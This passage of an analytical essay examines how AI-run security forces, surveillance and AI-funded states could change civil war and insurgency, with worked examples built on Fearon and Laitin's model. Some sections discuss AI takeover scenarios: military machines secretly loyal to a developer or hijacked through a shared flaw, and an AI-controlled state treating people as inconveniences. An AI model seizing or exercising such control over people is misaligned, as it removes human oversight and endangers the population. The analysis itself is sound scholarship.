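Obedient machines would probably affect who wins a rebellion more than whether one starts. The Afghan and Syrian governments fell when their soldiers stopped fighting, and East Germany's government lost control when its officials would not use force. Rebels could not count on obedient machines to stop fighting or refuse orders. But obedience would do less to stop a small band of rebels from forming, because that depends on whether the government can find them.

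The machines also might not obey the ruler. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military AI follow the law, and recommends that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. It also describes a system trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. A developer might have secretly made the machines loyal to someone else, or a hacker might find a flaw that many of them share.

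More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. If machines did the fighting, rulers might have less to fear from guerrillas and more to fear from anyone who could take command of the machines.

All this assumes that machines can do the work of soldiers and police. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that the necessary capabilities were far beyond those of existing AI. AI has since become much better at desk work and hacking, but a patrol also has to climb stairs, search houses and make arrests. No country has yet replaced its army or police with machines.

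Cost is another obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that operating a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour, and that mass production might bring this below $1. Suppose a country of ten million people has an income of $2,000 per head and wants one officer for every 50 people, about the ratio of soldiers and police to residents in Northern Ireland in the 1980s. It would need 200,000 officers. At 1,750 hours each, they would work 350 million hours a year.

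| | Yearly cost | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers paid $3,000 a year | $0.6 billion | 3% |
| Robots at $18 an hour | $6.3 billion | 32% |
| Robots at $1 an hour | $0.35 billion | 2% |

Even if robots could do the whole job, this country would have little reason to pay $18 an hour for them. Countries with high wages would probably buy them first, and those countries already have few insurgencies.

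### Recruits and money

AI could make recruits cheaper while making rebellion more dangerous. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that AGI could put many people out of work, sharply reduce wages and lead to unrest. In the wage comparison used earlier, a young man joins the rebels if they offer more than his wage plus the expected cost of capture. Suppose they offer $1,200 a year and capture would cost him $3,000. With a wage of $2,000, he stays at home even if there are no police. If automation takes away his wage, he joins unless his chance of capture is at least

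1,200 / 3,000 = 0.4

or 40 percent. Welfare payments could replace the wage as a deterrent, but only if they stopped when he joined. If he would receive them either way, they would not affect his choice. The government would therefore need to know who had joined, which is the problem it started with.

Insurgents also need money, which they have raised from drugs, diamonds and supporters abroad. Bullock and colleagues note that electronic payments have made economic activity more visible and helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India. But cryptocurrencies have created new ways to launder money. AI could trace payments faster, though it would need information from foreign banks as well as domestic ones. Payment records also would not show food that rebels took from villagers.

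The government's sources of revenue would change too. Kulveit et al. and Forethought both compare a state funded by taxes from AI to one funded by oil. Such a state depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them.

Oil exporters had more civil wars in Fearon and Laitin's data, perhaps because governments with oil revenue build weaker bureaucracies. A government that raised most of its revenue from a few data centers might likewise neglect the countryside. However, AI might make rural administration so cheap that the government would extend it anyway.

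### From screens to villages

A government can identify its targets and still fail to act. Bullock and colleagues describe a field test in which a machine-learning system flagged fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

The same gap would matter in a guerrilla war. Suppose AI detects 80 percent of rebel camps and the police reach a quarter of those before the rebels leave. They catch

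0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

or 20 percent of the camps. Perfect detection would raise this to only 25 percent, but reaching half of the detected camps in time would raise it to 40. This government would gain more from better roads and more patrols than from better AI.

Research on digital government rarely measures this kind of reach. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) points out that work on countries' AI capacity focuses on states and international bodies, without examining whether that capacity reaches households. A country could score well on such measures and still have villages with no officials and no reliable connection.

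Many states would also depend on AI they do not control. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that poorer states often have formal authority over digital systems that run on foreign infrastructure, and that states increasingly have to choose which great power's data and computing to rely on. Their capacity would depend on foreign support, as much of the Afghan government's did. If a foreign supplier cut off its AI, the police, the payment system and the public records could all stop working at the same time.

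AI-run infrastructure would need electricity, chips, spare parts and repairs. Bullock and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that identifies power supply and chip manufacturing as the most immediate limits on AI's growth. As long as people maintain the power lines and run the factories, they can refuse to work. Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, but this would require robots that can repair the whole system, including each other.

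These needs would not necessarily help rebels win. JNIM's attacks on fuel convoys in 2025 caused hardship in Bamako, but the army held the city. A government could also concentrate its guards around a few essential sites, far from the hills where guerrillas live.

### When rebels have AI too

The room for insurgency depends on the state's strength relative to that of its challengers, who may use the same technology. Müller-Crepon and colleagues found that relative strength mattered for roads, which help the state reach local leaders but also help those leaders organize. If AI tripled both sides' ability to reach and coordinate people, their relative strength would not change.

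Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which governments use AI to see what people are doing and people use it to hide it. Billions of AI agents working for private users could also produce more activity than a government could follow. If AI spread faster among private groups than in government, the state might become too weak to govern, and Bullock and colleagues name insurgency as one of the dangers.

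In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues call for researchers to develop stronger privacy protection and other tools to help citizens resist AI surveillance. But they think authoritarian governments already have the advantage, and they warn of an arms race in which changes to the surveillance systems could make citizens' tools useless.

Much would depend on who had the most capable AI. Forethought thinks it would be hard for a small group to take over a country if everyone had access to the same systems, because different groups could keep one another in check. But it expects access to become more concentrated because training costs are rising, companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and governments may restrict the most dangerous abilities. Rebels would then have weaker models and much less computing power than the government,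 and software alone would not give them aircraft or robots.

A foreign state could make up some of this difference. Outside support has often helped insurgents win, and a rival government could give them AI as capable as the state's own. An AI-run state with powerful rivals would therefore be more exposed to insurgency than a single world ruler, which is closer to the case Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider.

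### The dangerous transition

A new ruler might be weakest at the beginning. In Fearon and Laitin's data, civil war was more likely after a large change of regime, and especially just after independence. But newly independent governments had just lost the support of the imperial army, whereas a ruler who took power with a machine army would still have that army.

Human supporters are another weakness. Forethought argues that a coup leader could eventually replace even close allies with AI. If the allies foresee this, they have a reason to turn against the leader while the leader still needs them. The leader could promise to keep them, but would soon be strong enough to break the promise, like a government recovering from a civil war. By this reasoning, which Forethought does not develop, the leader could be in more danger while replacing allies with AI than at any time afterwards.

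Extending control quickly could also provoke resistance. Ying found that conflict became more likely in the five years after a large increase in the state's presence. AI might compress decades of expansion into a few years, and chiefs, officials and soldiers across the country could lose their positions at about the same time. After the American occupation authority dissolved Iraq's army in 2003, some former officers and soldiers joined the insurgency.

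Machines might also enforce rules that people are used to ignoring. In 2022 Tesla recalled driving software that let cars roll through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Bullock and colleagues use this case to show how automation can make a tolerated habit visible to regulators. Enforcing laws on land, grazing or smuggling just as strictly could anger many people in a region where the state had barely been present.

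Rebels would still need somewhere to survive, so anger alone would not produce an insurgency. A government that could police the whole country before its opponents organized might get through the dangerous years quickly. But if it could send orders everywhere and police only the cities, it would provoke resistance in the places where rebels could most easily hide.

### Extending the 2003 model

Fearon and Laitin's regression seems to offer a way to put a number on all this. Suppose AI makes the median country very rich, so that its income rises from $1,995 to $30,000 per head in 1985 dollars, while everything else stays the same. Each extra $1,000 changes the logarithm of the odds by −0.344, so the odds of a civil war starting are divided by

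*e*^(0.344 × (30 − 1.995)) = *e*^9.634 ≈ 15,000

The same calculation gives about 38,000 with the coefficient and median income from Fearon and Laitin's 2002 draft. With the published figures, the yearly risk falls from 1.16 percent to about 1 in 1.3 million. If all 161 countries in the data had this risk, a new civil war would start somewhere among them about once every 8,000 years.

So small a figure is not evidence that AI would end civil war, because it comes mostly from the shape of the equation. The model divides the odds by 1.41 for every extra $1,000, whether the country is poor or already rich, and here it does so 28 times in a row. But the 90th percentile of income is only $9,505, so almost all the data come from much poorer countries. If the model uses the logarithm of income instead, the coefficient is −0.78 and the odds are divided by only

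(30,000 / 1,995)^0.78 ≈ 8

| Income measured in | Odds divided by | Yearly risk per country | Time between new civil wars in 161 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 15,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 8,000 years |
| Logarithm of dollars | 8 | 1 in 700 | 4 years |

The two versions use the same wars and incomes. They differ by a factor of four at $9,505 and by a factor of about 1,800 at $30,000.

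Ordinary statistical uncertainty also grows greatly over such a distance. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.072, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to −0.49. At $30,000, that interval implies dividing the odds by anywhere from about 290 to 790,000. The estimated divisor also varies from about 5,000 to 41,000 across the five models in Fearon and Laitin's main table, which use different controls and lists of wars.

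No existing data could confirm a risk of one in a million. The richest tenth of Fearon and Laitin's data contains about 661 country-years. Even if no war had begun in any of them, a yearly risk of 0.45 percent would still be plausible, since

(1 − 0.0045)^661 ≈ 0.05

which means that countries with this risk would have a 5 percent chance of such a peaceful record. That risk is almost 6,000 times as high as the model's figure for $30,000.

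Income per head might also stop being a useful proxy for the strength of the state. AI could raise incomes without adding police, roads or officials, much as oil does, or it could strengthen the police in a country that stayed poor.

### Rulers who do not need their people

Fearon and Laitin's theory also assumes that the ruler wants most of the population alive and productive, and so has to find the rebels without ruining the lives of the people around them.

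Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials, and that AI could end this dependence. Suppose rebels hide in a district of 100,000 people and do $10 million of damage a year. If each resident brings the government $300 a year, expelling everyone would cost it $30 million a year, so it has a reason to look for the rebels instead. If AI produces most of the country's wealth and each resident brings in only $30, expelling everyone would cost $3 million a year, less than the damage.

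Human rulers might still hold back because of conscience, loyalty to their own people or fear of foreign governments. With AI in control, the outcome would depend on its goals. It might protect people because it valued them or because people had managed to give it that goal. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an AI-powered state might instead treat people as threats or inconveniences. They add that people could lose the land, energy and other resources they need to live, even without any intent to harm them.

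A ruler of this kind would also have less reason to negotiate. Insurgents who cannot defeat an army often try to make the war so damaging that the government offers them a settlement, as the IRA did. A ruler who had no human soldiers to lose and did not need the taxes lost to the war could let it go on. Rebels might survive in remote places for years without gaining anything.

Such a ruler might also face very few civil wars, as the 2003 model predicts, without people being any safer. Fearon and Laitin do not count massacres of people who could not fight back as civil wars, so these killings would not appear in their data.
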